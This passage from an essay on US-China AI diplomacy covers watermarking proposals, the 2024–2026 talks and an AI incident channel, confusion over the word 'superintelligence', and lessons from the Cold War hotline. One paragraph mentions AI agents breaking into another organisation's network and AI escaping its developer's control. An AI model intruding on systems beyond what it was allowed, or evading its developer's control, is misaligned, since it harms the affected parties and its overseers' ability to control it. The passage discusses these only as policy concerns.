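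A watermark can also prove that a system is military, but its absence can't prove the system is civilian, because a deceiver would leave it out. Members would therefore need audits, which could expose the same secrets as other inspections. Armies can also adapt open-weight models without buying anything from a member. Much of the fear in an AI race concerns the most capable civilian models, which the cartel's labels would do little to limit. The proposal could correct some mistakes about how much AI a rival has put into its weapons, but not a mistaken belief that a company is about to reach superintelligence.

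### The American and Chinese talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao and colleagues recount that Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that November that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington in September, and that the next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

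The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China kept "AI" in its own name for the talks, and its state media still used the term when the two leaders met again in November.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". A Chinese analyst who took the word in its usual sense might think he was claiming that the United States had already built it. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and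 published reports on AI terminology, which may help prevent such misreadings.

By November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and said they were setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Russian outlet's report does not make clear whether the exchange due by November had taken place.

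Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that this agreement was not in any written statement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more general remarks by Xi, who said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. If China later deployed a highly autonomous weapon, Washington might accuse it of breaking a promise that Beijing didn't think it had made.

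An incident channel can help correct beliefs about a particular event, such as whether a hack was an attack or an accident. Xiao and colleagues warn that governments may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could have used such a channel to explain. But OpenAI would first have had to work out what had happened and report it, and Beijing would have had to believe the explanation. A government could also use the channel to pass off sabotage as the work of an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

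Regular talks can also reduce misperception of preferences and thresholds. Patell and Guest expect repeated contact to give Beijing fresh evidence of American aims, which matters if those aims may change. It could also help Washington notice that Beijing was considering an attack. Beijing could describe the actions that would make it attack, but it would have reason to exaggerate its readiness to do so. If its real action threshold is 20 percent, for example, persuading Washington that it is 10 percent may make Washington hold back sooner. Washington knows Beijing has this incentive and may discount the warning, even if it is true.

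### What the Cold War hotline could correct

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a direct line, which used teletype machines instead of telephones so that each side had time to translate and think.

The hotline worked well for explaining a visible move before the other side could misread it. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. When American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what they were doing, so that Moscow wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

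Later agreements dealt with accidents and close encounters. Under a 1971 agreement, each superpower had to notify the other of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required captains to keep their distance and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Following these rules made a captain less likely to be mistaken for an attacker. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints, and each could point to specific rules the other had broken.

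Such rules are harder to apply to AI incidents. A captain normally knows where the ship's guns are pointing, but a developer may not know what its agents are doing on someone else's network. The victim may not know whose agents they are, or even that an incident has occurred.

The hotline also couldn't stop leaders from lying. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter said publicly that this was false and that the invasion had changed his opinion of the Soviet leadership. He learned something about Soviet preferences from the invasion and the lie, rather than from what Brezhnev meant him to believe.

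The hotline between Washington and Moscow could not correct a mistake that nobody had noticed. In November 1983, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. American leaders learned of it mostly afterward, so at the time they had no reason to use the hotline to explain the exercise.

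A rival may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined the American defense secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.
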